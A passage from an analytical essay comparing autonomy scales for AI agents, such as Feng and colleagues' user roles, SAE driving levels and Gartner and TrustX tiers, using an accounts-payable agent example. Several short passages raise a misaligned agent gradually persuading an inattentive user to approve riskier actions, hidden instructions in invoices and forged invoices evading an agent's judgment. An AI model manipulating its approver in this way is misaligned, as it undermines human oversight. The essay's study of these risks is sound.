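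At L2 the agent drafts a plan, which she edits directly. She gives it the reports to read and summarise, and handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. If it keeps repeating the same steps without progress or cites papers that don't exist, she can take over and finish its part.

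The L3 agent plans and does most of the work. The user can't rewrite its plan, but she can tell it to leave out the quantitative analysis until she has seen the research questions, and it then produces a new plan. As it works, it asks her which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with her. She can comment on its findings, pause it and have it repeat a step, but she can't take control of it.

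At L4 the user may say beforehand when the agent needs her approval, for instance whenever it reaches a login screen. The agent shows her its plan for transparency but doesn't ask for feedback. It chooses the datasets, ignores articles it can't open, and turns to her when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. If she refuses, it offers other formats.

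The L5 agent goes from request to finished report without the user's help. It changes its plan when it hits an obstacle, chooses its own research questions and rewrites the report several times. The user can read the activity log or switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues list the off-switch as a required control only at L5. They probably expect agents at lower levels to have one too, but they don't say that the controls accumulate. An integrator who follows the list could therefore build an L4 agent that nobody can stop.

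### A test at each boundary

Neighbouring levels differ in several details, but one difference matters most at each boundary. Between L1 and L2, the main difference is who plans. An L1 user decides what to do and in what order, even if the agent could have produced a plan, while an L2 agent takes part in the planning. Feng and colleagues do not specify where the L1 user's long-term planning ends and the short-term planning that any agent has to do begins. For example, an assistant that writes a single function still decides which steps the function needs.

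L2 and L3 differ in whether the user can take over and edit the agent's work directly. The wording is loose, since at L3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking control, which doesn't rule one out. In the research example, the user and the agent share a computer, so an L3 agent would have to keep its findings where she can comment on them but not edit them.

An L3 agent asks the user for preferences, while an L4 agent asks only for sign-off and for help with blockers, the problems it can't resolve alone. The L3 agent would ask what she wants in the final report, while the L4 agent would pick a format and ask her to confirm it. The difference shrinks if she rejects a few formats, because by then she has told the agent her preference by elimination.

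An agent is at L5 when the user's only input is the off-switch. This is the clearest of the four tests, but restatements of the scale have already changed it. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the L5 user can only monitor. Read strictly, that means an agent with an off-switch and no other controls fits no level. The restatements also differ at L4. The TrustX framework requires the agent to get the user's approval in specified risk scenarios, while *Defining AI Agents* mentions only blockers that the agent cannot resolve. Feng and colleagues include both, because they count the sign-off on a consequential action as a kind of blocker. An integrator working from the TrustX summary would look for a list of risky actions, while one working from *Defining AI Agents* would look at how the agent handles failure.

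SAE has a flow chart that leads from a few yes-or-no questions to a single level. Feng and colleagues have none, but one can put their four tests into the same form. Give each of these a value of 1 if it is true of the agent and 0 if it isn't:

- $q_1$: the agent does at least part of the long-term planning.
- $q_2$: the user cannot take over or directly edit its work.
- $q_3$: the agent settles matters of preference itself.
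- $q_4$: the user can give no input except through the off-switch.

Then

$$\text{level} = 1 + q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4, \qquad \text{provided } q_1 \ge q_2 \ge q_3 \ge q_4.$$

The proviso means that an agent with a 1 on any test also has a 1 on all the earlier ones. Six of the sixteen possible combinations make no sense, because a user who can give no input can't take over or state a preference. Only five of the remaining ten satisfy the proviso. The other five describe agents that someone could build but that have no definite level. In one of them, a programmer plans all the work herself, gives the agent one small job at a time, and can edit everything it writes, but lets it make every choice of style and method. She is an operator by the planning test, but the agent makes the kind of decision that Feng and colleagues say an L1 agent should leave to her.

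Driving features don't have this problem, partly because SAE excludes awkward cases. A system that watches the road and warns the driver, without steering or braking, would break the sequence from steering to watching to fallback. SAE International places it outside the taxonomy because it does none of the driving and leaves the driver's role unchanged. In an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), someone who worked on J3016 insists that there is no "Level 2-Plus" and there are "no in-betweens", which nobody could say about the user roles, L1 to L5.

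### An agent that never asks but can be interrupted

Suppose a coding agent works overnight without asking its user anything. The user can stop it at any moment, edit the files it has written and let it continue. The agent scores 1, 0, 1, 0 on the four tests, so it has no definite level.

An integrator who starts from the bottom of the scale would rule out L1 because the agent does the planning, then stop at L2 because the user can take over and edit. Starting from the top, the same integrator would rule out L5 because the user can give input, then stop at L4 because the agent never asks for preferences. Feng and colleagues don't say which order to apply the tests in. Their definition of autonomy points to the upper end, since the developer designed this agent to need no user involvement, but their list of controls points to L2, where the main requirement is that the user can take over. If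 the provider's claims apply only up to L3, the integrator would conclude that they cover this agent when starting from the bottom but not when starting from the top.

They do settle a narrower case, placing an agent at L5 if the only way to interrupt it is to shut it down completely.

In a car, the driver's ability to interrupt wouldn't determine the level. A level 2 system disengages as soon as the driver asks, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the roles by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. A driver may also take the wheel back from a level 3 feature, and the feature is still classed as level 3.

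### An agent that consults on the plan and needs approval only for payments

An agent that asks the user to comment on its plan is at L3, provided the user can't edit the plan directly. Direct editing would suggest L2. The request rules out L4 because, according to Feng and colleagues, an L4 agent comes to the user only with blockers, which agents at lower levels also bring.

But the rule can lower an agent's level without changing how its user reviews each action. The accounts-payable agent, whose clerk can only approve or reject, fits most naturally at L4. Suppose the integrator has the agent ask the clerk every Monday which suppliers to pay first, and changes nothing else. The agent now consults its user, so it moves down to L3, although the clerk still approves or rejects each payment with a single click. If the provider's claims apply only up to L3, adding the question brings the agent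 within them.

The provider might object that one question a week is not consultation. The objection is reasonable, since the L3 agent in the research example consults its user on the plan, the literature and the references. But Feng and colleagues set no minimum. They leave open the question of when an agent should consult its user, and suggest that the agent might decide this itself.

### An agent that decides which actions are consequential

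Feng and colleagues would place this agent at L4, though they admit that it may struggle to tell which actions matter. They say that an L4 user "may" specify conditions for approval in advance, so she doesn't have to. For cases where she doesn't, they list how to detect consequential actions as an open question.

Two agents with very different safeguards can thus share a level. In the accounts-payable agent, the send tool blocks any draft the clerk hasn't approved, regardless of the model's judgment. Another integrator might let the model use the send tool freely and instruct it to ask before "unusual" payments. If the model classifies a forged invoice as routine, the payment goes out without approval, and the clerk is in effect an observer for that payment. The agent is still at L4 because its developer designed it to ask.

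The controls that an L4 agent must offer include approval conditions that the user can customise. If only the model decides when to ask and the user can't add a rule, the agent lacks a required control. It can't be at L5 either, since it accepts approvals and refusals. Feng and colleagues don't say how to classify an agent that has the behaviour of a level without all of its controls.

### An agent whose approver is another AI

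Feng and colleagues explicitly allow an AI to be the user. If a purchasing agent asks a payment agent to pay a bill and then approves the payment, the payment agent is at L4. Their example with the chatbot and the medical agent strongly supports this reading.

It also means that a level belongs to an agent and its user together. Write $\mathrm{level}(a, u)$ for the level of agent $a$ with respect to user $u$, and suppose a manager $m$ starts the purchasing agent $b$ in the morning and then only reads its log. With $p$ for the payment agent,

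$$\mathrm{level}(p, b) = 4 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{level}(b, m) = 5.$$

The integrator can truthfully report that the payment agent has an approver, even though no person sees any payment before it is sent. A provider that wants a human approver has to say "human", since "L4" doesn't imply it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adds the word when it adopts the scale, describing an agent's autonomy "in relation to its human user". A company using that framework and a provider using the original scale could therefore both use the label L4 but disagree about whether an AI approver counts.

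The text doesn't settle a similar case, in which the manager asks the payment agent directly and the integrator adds a separate AI reviewer that blocks suspicious payments. The reviewer didn't issue the request, so it isn't the user, and its checks shouldn't lower the agent's autonomy level. If the manager only reads the log, the payment agent is at L5. It was at L4 in the earlier arrangement, although an AI checks every payment in both arrangements.

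The same definition is hard to apply to the accounts-payable clerk. Her agent starts work when an invoice arrives in the mailbox, and she never issues a request. Read literally, the definition might make the user the finance director who commissioned the agent and looks at its log once a month, which would suggest L5. Most people would call the clerk the user, because she fits the approver role exactly, but that departs from the definition. When a deployment involves several people, the provider and the integrator need to name the person whose role sets the level.

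### What the agent scale has in place of a task, a fallback and an ODD

The description of J3016 so far follows the April 2021 edition, which may no longer be current. The document reseller Nimonik lists an SAE International edition dated 20 September 2026 as the current revision. According to the catalogue entry, the new edition has new plain-language descriptions of the levels, still assigns roles by design, and is not a safety standard, so the comparison below should hold for it too.

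| | SAE driving levels | Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | A driving feature | An agent in relation to its user |
| Who assigns the roles | The manufacturer, by design | The developer, by design |
| Task | The dynamic driving task | Whatever the user requests |
| Who watches for trouble | Driver up to level 2, system from level 3 | The user may watch; the scale names no one who must |
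| Who acts on failure | Driver, fallback-ready user or system, depending on the level | User up to L4, agent at L5 |
| Safe state after a failure | Minimal risk condition | Not defined |
| Operating conditions | Limited ODD at levels 1 to 4, stated with the level | Not part of the level |

Both scales assign roles according to a system's design, so a clerk who approves drafts without reading them is still the approver. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The agent's level stays the same even if either problem occurs. Feng and colleagues also propose estimating an agent's level from how much help it needs in tests, which measures its performance rather than its design.

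Every car needs someone or something to steer, control the speed and watch the road, so SAE can ask who does each of these. An agent's tasks have no such fixed parts, since it may review literature in the morning and repair software in the afternoon. Feng and colleagues therefore use general activities: planning, carrying out the work, stating preferences and approving. These suit the research request well because it needs a plan. The accounts-payable agent leaves hardly any planning to divide, because the integrator, who has no role on the scale, set the steps (read the invoice, look up the supplier, draft the payment) before the clerk started using it.

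When a task has no fixed parts, the agent also gets one level for very different actions. The accounts-payable agent reads mail and looks up records without asking anyone, but it needs approval to send money. "L4" describes only the payments, although the agent does both kinds of action within a minute.

At SAE level 2, the driver has a duty to watch for trouble. The agent scale has no equivalent duty, which is perhaps the largest difference between the two scales. The observer at L5 can read the activity log but does not have to, so an agent is at the same level whether someone reads its log all day or nobody opens it. Several of the agent roles, particularly towards the top of the scale, are closer to permissions than to the jobs that SAE's roles assign.

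SAE specifies a fallback, meaning who acts when the system fails or leaves its ODD. For agents, the nearest equivalent up to L4 is the user, whom the agent turns to when it hits a blocker. At L5 the agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the blocker. Each level therefore has a fallback, but only for problems the agent recognises. If a forged invoice looks genuine, the agent doesn't hit a blocker, because it sees nothing wrong. By contrast, the fallback-ready user at SAE level 3 must also respond to obvious vehicle faults that the system hasn't noticed.

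Feng and colleagues also don't say what the agent should do if the user doesn't answer. A research agent can wait, but an agent that has moved half the records from an old database to a new one may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. SAE uses the minimal risk condition for this purpose. Feng and colleagues include an off-switch but list what happens after someone uses it as an open question.

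Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from the operational environment, and the SAE level number also leaves out the surroundings. But SAE's usage specification pairs the number with an operational design domain (ODD), and engineers write standards for such pairs. METI, Japan's economy ministry, reports on two that appeared in 2026, ISO 23792-1 and 23792-2. They cover "motorway chauffeur systems", a name that includes part of the ODD. These systems do all the driving on motorways under certain conditions, with a human driver as the fallback-ready user.

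Feng and colleagues come closest to this with their proposed autonomy certificate. An outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operational environment. A new tool, such as the accounts-payable agent's fifth, could invalidate the certificate even if the agent's level stayed the same. However, they don't say how precisely the certificate should describe the environment. For their own example agent, they name only a computer with a popular operating system, a file system, a browser and a terminal. For an agent that pays invoices, the relevant conditions would include who can send mail to the mailbox, whose bank accounts the agent can pay into and how large a payment can be.

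## Other scales of agent autonomy and what each one grades

Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles is one of many, so a provider and an integrator who agree on "level 3" may have different scales in mind. Some scales grade who makes the decisions, while others grade what the AI does, what a company allows it to do, or how much damage it could cause. Two scales can give the same agent different numbers without either being wrong. For a level to mean the same thing to both parties, they must place a deployment at the same level, so they first need to know what the scale grades.

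### Who decides and who acts

Numbered levels of automation go back to the 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Sheridan and Verplank. It reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors, and how the operator's work depends on the degree of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

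*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ends of a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person makes and implements all decisions, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and informs the person only if it decides to. At levels 2 to 4 the computer proposes and the person chooses. At level 5 the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the proposal in time. From level 7 up it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards.

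On this scale, the accounts-payable agent's payments are at level 5, because the send tool works only on drafts the clerk has approved. Its searches are at a higher level, because the agent reads the mailbox and looks up suppliers without asking, and the clerk's screen doesn't show which messages it read. If she can find out by opening a log, the searches are at level 8, where the computer reports only on request. An integrator would therefore grade the whole agent 5 by its most consequential action or 8 by its most independent one.

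The scale separates some designs that other scales might treat alike. Suppose the integrator changes the send tool so that every draft goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk has rejected it. Her screen and its two buttons stay the same, but the payments have moved from level 5 to level 6. If she is ill that day, all the payments go out, whereas under the old design none would have gone out without her approval.

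Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The accounts-payable agent gathers and analyses information on its own, proposes a payment, and carries it out only after the clerk approves. Four grades describe this agent better than one, but a claim that holds "up to level N" would then need a separate limit for each stage.

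### The AI's role, its share of the work and its control of the program

Morris and colleagues' scale, whose role names clash with those of Feng and colleagues, grades the part the AI plays for a person. It runs from level 0, no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent at level 5. Going by the names alone, readers could disagree about whether software that prepares payments for someone to sign is a consultant (level 2) or an expert (level 4).

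Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the SAE levels and grade how much a system does unaided. This is fairly clear for a car, because driving always consists of the same few jobs. For the accounts-payable agent, the grade depends on how one measures help. The agent does nearly all the work between the arrival of an invoice and the payment, and the clerk contributes one click. The agent works almost unaided if help is measured by effort, but it is near the bottom of the scale if help is measured by dependence on a person, because it can't complete a payment without her.

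Mitchell and colleagues (2025) grade how much of the program's flow the model controls. Their scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. They are more interested in the top of the scale than in the levels below it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites them for the argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

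Program flow and human approval vary independently. The integrator could write ordinary code that opens each invoice, looks up the supplier and fills in a draft, with the model only reading the amount and account number off the PDF. Or it could let the model choose which of the four tools to use next. The clerk would see the same drafts and could reject them in either design, so a scale of user roles would probably give both the same level, while Mitchell and colleagues' scale would place them far apart. The difference matters if an invoice contains hidden instructions, because the model in the first design could act on them only by filling in a wrong number.

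### What an organisation permits

An employee may be perfectly able to sign a contract and still need her manager's permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to agents. They work at ExxonMobil, and their framework has two scales. Autonomous Capability Levels, C1 to C5, grade what an agent can do. Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, grade what the organisation authorises it to do:

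- At A1, the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- At A2, it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- At A3, it carries out tasks of several steps under human supervision.
- At A4, people set the goal and the constraints beforehand, and don't approve individual actions.
- At A5, people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

An agent's capability level limits how much autonomy an organisation may allow it. An agent at C3 can plan and call tools to complete a task that a person has defined, and the organisation may allow it A3 at most. Zheng and colleagues describe a deployed system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 because it works out for itself how to "find and fix" a gap, but allow it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. A second system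 helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3 but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

The accounts-payable agent seems to belong at A3. It starts when an invoice arrives, without a person calling it, which rules out A1, and it does more than advise. Under the definition of A3, an agent's actions must require human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to mitigate the harm. Any one of these is enough, so the clerk's approval satisfies the definition. But a summary further down the same page describes A3 agents as "supervised, interruptible, and reversible", which makes reversibility a requirement. The manufacturer can't reverse a payment unless the banks recover the money, so the agent isn't at A3 on this wording. It isn't at A4 either, because people at A4 don't approve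 individual actions.

An agent may also operate below its authorised level. If the manufacturer authorises the agent at A4 but leaves the clerk's approval step switched on, the agent works as it did at A3. A provider whose claims hold "up to A3" would have to say whether it means the authorised level or the level at which the agent actually operates. The actual level determines the current risk, but an A4 authorisation lets someone switch off the approval step later without further permission.

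The organisation bases the allowed level partly on whether it finds the risk acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that other companies judge this with their own risk assessments. Two manufacturers may therefore allow the same agent different levels if one is more cautious. This is sensible for internal governance, since each company bears its own losses. But the provider can't predict from a description of the agent which level a customer will report.

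### A level for each task

Hasan and colleagues go further and deny that an agent has a level of its own. In their model of software development, autonomy is a function of the situation:

$$\text{AutonomyLevel} = f(\text{Task}, \text{Context}, \text{CollaborationPattern}).$$

Context includes the applicable regulations and the type of system under development. A collaboration pattern specifies how the participants coordinate and who decides. The level reflects four kinds of authority: to execute a task, to split it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks without an external trigger, and to change how the participants work together.

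| Level | Execute | Split | Start | Change the collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, but the five levels use only four, because the answers for AL0 and AL1 are all no if suggestions don't count as execution. Under Hasan and colleagues' definition of task initiation, the table has no row for a coding agent that splits a repair into steps but never starts a repair unprompted. Their description of AL3 does cover this agent, because it mentions an agent that starts *sub-tasks* within its assigned work.

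The accounts-payable agent is AL2 because it executes payments, follows steps that the integrator set, and starts work when an invoice triggers it. However, Hasan and colleagues also list the human's part in the decisions at each level, which could suggest AL1 or AL3 instead. At AL1, people must confirm any operational use of the agent's output, as the clerk does with a draft. At AL3, critical decisions need human approval, and sending money is arguably critical. At AL2, the human's part is "context-dependent". AL2 is still the best answer, but someone who starts from the clerk's role instead of the agent's could reasonably choose another level.

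Their own example is a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank software requirements. When the tool generates requirements, the developer and quality tester agents only make suggestions, so they are at AL1. When it ranks the requirements, the same two agents, unchanged and running on the same model, produce rankings that count towards the result, so they move to AL2.

If the level varies with the task, the phrase "level of the deployment" has no meaning until the parties agree how to combine the levels. The cautious rule is to take the highest:

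$$\mathrm{level}(D) = \max_{t}\, \mathrm{level}(D, t),$$

where $t$ ranges over the tasks in deployment $D$. Under this rule the accounts-payable agent is at 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because of its searches, even though nobody worries much about those.

Taking the highest level can also give too low a grade when applied to a system's components instead of its tasks. In Zheng and colleagues' data-repair system, each specialised sub-agent is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it combines their work to pursue a larger goal. C3 and C4 are capability grades, but permissions can combine in a similar way. If one agent may only edit supplier records and another may only pay the account on file, together they can pay anyone.

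### Scales that count access and damage

Industry analysts tend to define an agent's level partly by its access. IT-Online reports that the research firm Gartner published four levels in May 2026: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. Agents at levels 1 and 2 can only read. Level 3 agents can write data or send messages, but only after a person approves each action. Level 4 agents act within set limits while people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

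The accounts-payable agent's level depends on whether "writing data" includes drafts. Most readers would put it at level 3 because the clerk approves every payment. But the agent writes each draft into the banking system without asking, before the clerk sees it. If that counts as writing data, the agent has taken an unapproved action and is at level 4. The integrator could keep it at level 3 by storing drafts in a separate file until the clerk approves them, though this would hardly change the risk.

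The TrustX framework has a different aim, since its result is a risk tier: low, medium or high. A reviewer selects one of Feng and colleagues' user roles and also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include the actions it can take, the systems it can reach, whether people can undo its actions, and how sensitive its data is. The result is high risk if the role is L5 or if any dimension scores 3. Write $s_1, \dots, s_{12}$ for the scores. As the rules stand, they come down to

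$$\text{tier} = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the user role is L5,} \\ \max(s_1, \dots, s_{12}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rules also mention the average score, but it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk. L3 and L4 are supposed to lift a borderline agent from low to medium, though it is hard to see which agents could be borderline. So the four roles from operator to approver make little or no difference to the tier.

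The accounts-payable agent is almost certainly high risk, because it reaches a third-party system, the bank, and makes payments that are hard to reverse. A reviewer might question whether an agent that can send only approved drafts has "full transaction execution authority", but a single 3 elsewhere is enough to make it high risk. The clerk's approval would not lower the tier, however carefully she worked. That may suit a company deciding which agents to examine first, but it means a provider can't use the tier to state which kind of human oversight its claims depend on.

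Another approach assigns a level to each class of action, such as reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, instead of to the whole agent. The accounts-payable agent would read and write drafts on its own, spend only with approval, and delete nothing. Each of these levels is easier to agree on than a single overall level, and no one has to choose between reporting 5 and 8.

The parties still have to agree which class an action belongs to. The extra tool that edits supplier records would count as writing, since someone can restore the old account number once they notice the change. But changing that number redirects the next payment, so the edit could arguably count as spending.

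### Five scales and one agent

The accounts-payable agent receives at least two defensible grades on four of the following scales.

| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Who assigns the level | Do tools or surroundings enter? | The accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Who decides and acts | 10 | Whoever describes the interaction | No | 5 for payments, 8 for searches |
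| Allowed Autonomy Levels | Authority granted to the agent | 5 | The organisation that deploys it | Yes, in the organisation's risk assessment | A3, or no level |
| Software-engineering metamodel | Four kinds of authority, task by task | 5 | Whoever designs the working method | Yes, through the context | AL2, perhaps AL1 or AL3 |
| Gartner's levels | Access and human approval | 4 | The company that uses the agent | Yes, as read or write access | 3, or 4 if drafts count |
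| TrustX risk tiers | Possible harm | 3 | The company's reviewer | Yes, in most dimensions | High |

These grades can't be converted into one another with a simple table. Hasan and colleagues map their own levels to the ten levels of automation, but offer the mapping only as a guide to interpretation. They match AL2 with levels 5 and 6, and AL3 with levels 6 and 7, so an agent at level 6, where a person has a limited time to veto, could be at either AL2 or AL3. A provider that tested its model at level 6 would not know which of the two it had tested.

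### The same word at both ends of a scale

Some of the confusion comes from the words "consultant" and "collaborator", which appear in opposite orders in Morris and colleagues' scale and Feng and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, so a collaborator is more autonomous than a consultant, because an AI that collaborates with people does more than one they only consult. Feng and colleagues name the user's role, so the agent is more autonomous when the user is a consultant, because a user whom the agent only consults does less than one who collaborates with it.

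Gartner uses "observe" for level 1, where an agent can only read and report, but Feng and colleagues use "observer" for the user of an L5 agent, at the opposite end of the scale. An integrator who remembers that the provider's claims cover "the observer level" could therefore build either the most restricted agent or the least restricted one. "Operator" is also ambiguous. For Feng and colleagues, the operator is the user of an L1 agent, while Zheng and colleagues compare a C3 agent to a junior operator and a C4 agent to a senior operator.

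Level numbers, like level names, mean different things on different scales. At Gartner's level 3, a person approves every action. At AL3, a person approves critical decisions, and the agent may start sub-tasks by itself. At Feng and colleagues' L3, the agent does most of the work and asks for the user's preferences. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 3, the computer doesn't act at all.

Suppose the provider tests its model in an agent whose user approves every action, and promises that its claims hold "up to level 3", meaning level 3 on Gartner's scale. The integrator builds an agent that splits up each day's invoices, pays the routine ones and asks the clerk only about large amounts. It uses the metamodel to grade this agent AL3. Both companies have applied their scales correctly, but the provider has never tested an agent that makes payments without approval.

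### The case for dropping levels altogether

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy". The task force that wrote it advised the department on unmanned aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, and reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels. The armed services had spent considerable time and money debating definitions, and the competing definitions had confused developers, buyers, operators and commanders.

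Its main objection is to the idea that a system has one level. A mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once, and a person may control some while the computer handles the rest, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time. The division of work can also change during the mission, as when an aircraft takes off automatically and a person then directs its sensors. The accounts-payable agent is a simple example of a system at two levels, with its searches at level 8 and its payments at level 5.

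The Defense Science Board didn't blame Sheridan for this. It said his levels were a vocabulary for describing the interaction between person and machine at a given moment, and that later readers mistook them for a ranking of increasingly advanced machines. Critics also complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* makes a similar point in reply, that the original paper was never meant to give such guidance.

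The task force also thought that levels draw attention to the machine and away from the people who work with it. It noted that a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft often had 170 people supporting it, after demand outgrew the designers' plans. The aircraft's level doesn't show how many people are on the ground. In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers consider three things: which user each function supports, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and what the system gives up for each gain, such as giving up resilience for optimal performance.

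Much of this is advice about design, but a provider writing a safety claim needs a level only to mark which deployments the claim covers. The objection that a system can be at several levels at once still applies fully, because the claim must give a single level for each deployment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a less drastic position in its framework Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which describes a system on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from people. The accounts-payable agent has a simple mission and little independence, but a difficult environment, since anyone can email it a forged invoice. A second agent that checks the company's own ledgers overnight, with nobody watching, has more independence and a much easier environment. Neither agent is lower than the other on every axis. Ranking them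 with a single number would require deciding how to weigh independence against the difficulty of the environment, and the two companies might well decide differently.

A single scale from human control to machine control also can't represent changes that increase both. For example, the integrator could add a program that compares the account number on each invoice with the one on file and marks any difference in red. This would make the system more automated and give the clerk more control over where the money goes.

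### What naming the scale in the contract would settle

A provider can resolve the clash between names by stating in the contract which scale it uses, for example by writing "Gartner's level 3" or "L3 as Feng and colleagues define it". It then doesn't matter how many other scales there are. Engineers do the same with units and standards. A contract that specifies a temperature in degrees Celsius is clear, even though other people use Fahrenheit.

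Naming the scale helps with confusion between scales, which probably causes the largest errors, but not with disagreements about how to apply a single scale. Two parties can read the same paper by Zheng and colleagues and still disagree about whether A3 allows an irreversible payment. Naming the scale also doesn't settle whether the level applies to the agent, a task or the whole deployment, the question the Defense Science Board raised.

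Companies also often work from a summary instead of the original. Zheng and colleagues' summary of the user roles describes L1 users as people who manage "planning, invocation, or approval before actions", and L4 users as approvers whom the agent involves only in high-consequence situations. The accounts-payable clerk approves sixty payments a day before the agent sends them, and most are routine. An integrator who relied on this summary could therefore place her agent at L1, although L4 is the more natural reading of the original. The contract would then name the right scale but give a level that is three too low.

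Anyone who proposes a scale could test whether people apply it consistently by giving several of them the same descriptions of agents and comparing their answers. Zheng and colleagues want criteria that lead different reviewers to consistent conclusions, but leave studying how their judgements vary to future work. Meanwhile, a provider and an integrator could each grade twenty hypothetical deployments before signing and compare their grades. If the claims hold up to A3, it is harmless if one grades a deployment A1 and the other A2. The dangerous cases are those that the integrator places at or below A3 and the provider places above it. Even one or two of these among the twenty would show that naming the scale isn't enough.

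## Whether a claim tested at one level carries to others

Suppose the provider and the integrator have named a scale and agree on the level of each of their twenty hypothetical deployments. The provider has tested its model in the accounts-payable agent, which is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and its safety claim was true there. To write "our claims hold up to L4", the provider also needs order and sufficiency to hold. Order means that a claim true of an agent at L4 is also true of the same agent at L3, L2 and L1. Sufficiency means that a claim true of one agent at L4 is true of every other agent at that level.

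### The argument for going down the scale

The argument for order has three premises:

1. The provider gathered its evidence at level N.
2. With the tools and the environment fixed, a lower level adds human involvement.
3. Added human involvement never raises the risk in question.

If all of them are true, the claim holds at every lower level. Let $r(\ell)$ be the risk at level $\ell$ with the tools and environment fixed. The premises then give

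$$r(1) \le r(2) \le \dots \le r(N),$$

and a provider that has shown $r(N)$ to be acceptable has nothing left to test. Feng and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they suggest that a developer could use proof of L3 behaviour in a safety case. Their ground is that an L3 agent will ask its user for advice before it acts in certain high-stakes situations.

The level at which the provider gathered its evidence is on record, but evidence from L4 is always about an agent and an approver together. If the approver was one of the provider's engineers, rested and watching for errors, the result may not apply to a clerk with sixty invoices to approve on a Friday afternoon, even though both are working at L4.

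### Lower levels can change the kind of involvement

The user roles differ in what the person does, and a person can do more in total while checking less. Describing a lower level as adding human involvement obscures this difference because it treats involvement as a single quantity.

An L1 agent may act once its user has explicitly invoked it. Suppose the integrator rebuilds the accounts-payable agent at L1. The clerk now decides which invoices to pay and in what order, and for each one she types "pay this". The agent reads the invoice, fills in the account number and sends the money. The clerk is more involved than she was at L4, but she no longer sees the account number before the money leaves, so a forged invoice that she could have rejected at L4 now goes through. A careful integrator would keep the approval step, but the definition of L1 does not require it for an action that the user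 has invoked.

At L2 the user does some of the work herself. If the clerk drafts half of the payments and the agent drafts the rest, she spends more time on invoices and less on the agent's drafts. She also needs new permission to edit those drafts. So the tools and the environment change with the level, although the premise was that they would stay fixed.

With cars, a lower level can also remove a safeguard. SAE's levels are nominal, and going from level 4 to level 3 moves responsibility for the fallback from the system to a person. A manufacturer that kept the automatic safe stop and added an alert driver would satisfy the premise, but its feature would still be at level 4. Whether going down to level 3 raises the risk depends on how well people perform the fallback.

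### How quickly drivers take over

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers resume control from an automated system. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in one analysis they cite, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 715 metres in 19.79 seconds.

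The spread of takeover times matters more than the average, because the distribution has a long tail of drivers who need far more time than the mean. A car that allows for the average driver gives them too little time. Liang and colleagues also caution that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators, where much of this research is done. Four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers show shorter times, with means from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

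In the level 3 simulator experiment *Highly automated driving*, drivers could read a text on a side screen while the car drove. When the car prompted them to take over, they had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. That is nearly three times the average takeover time, but less than half the mean in the slowest study. The eight seconds also cover only regaining control, and a driver who has just looked up from a text may still not know what is in the next lane.

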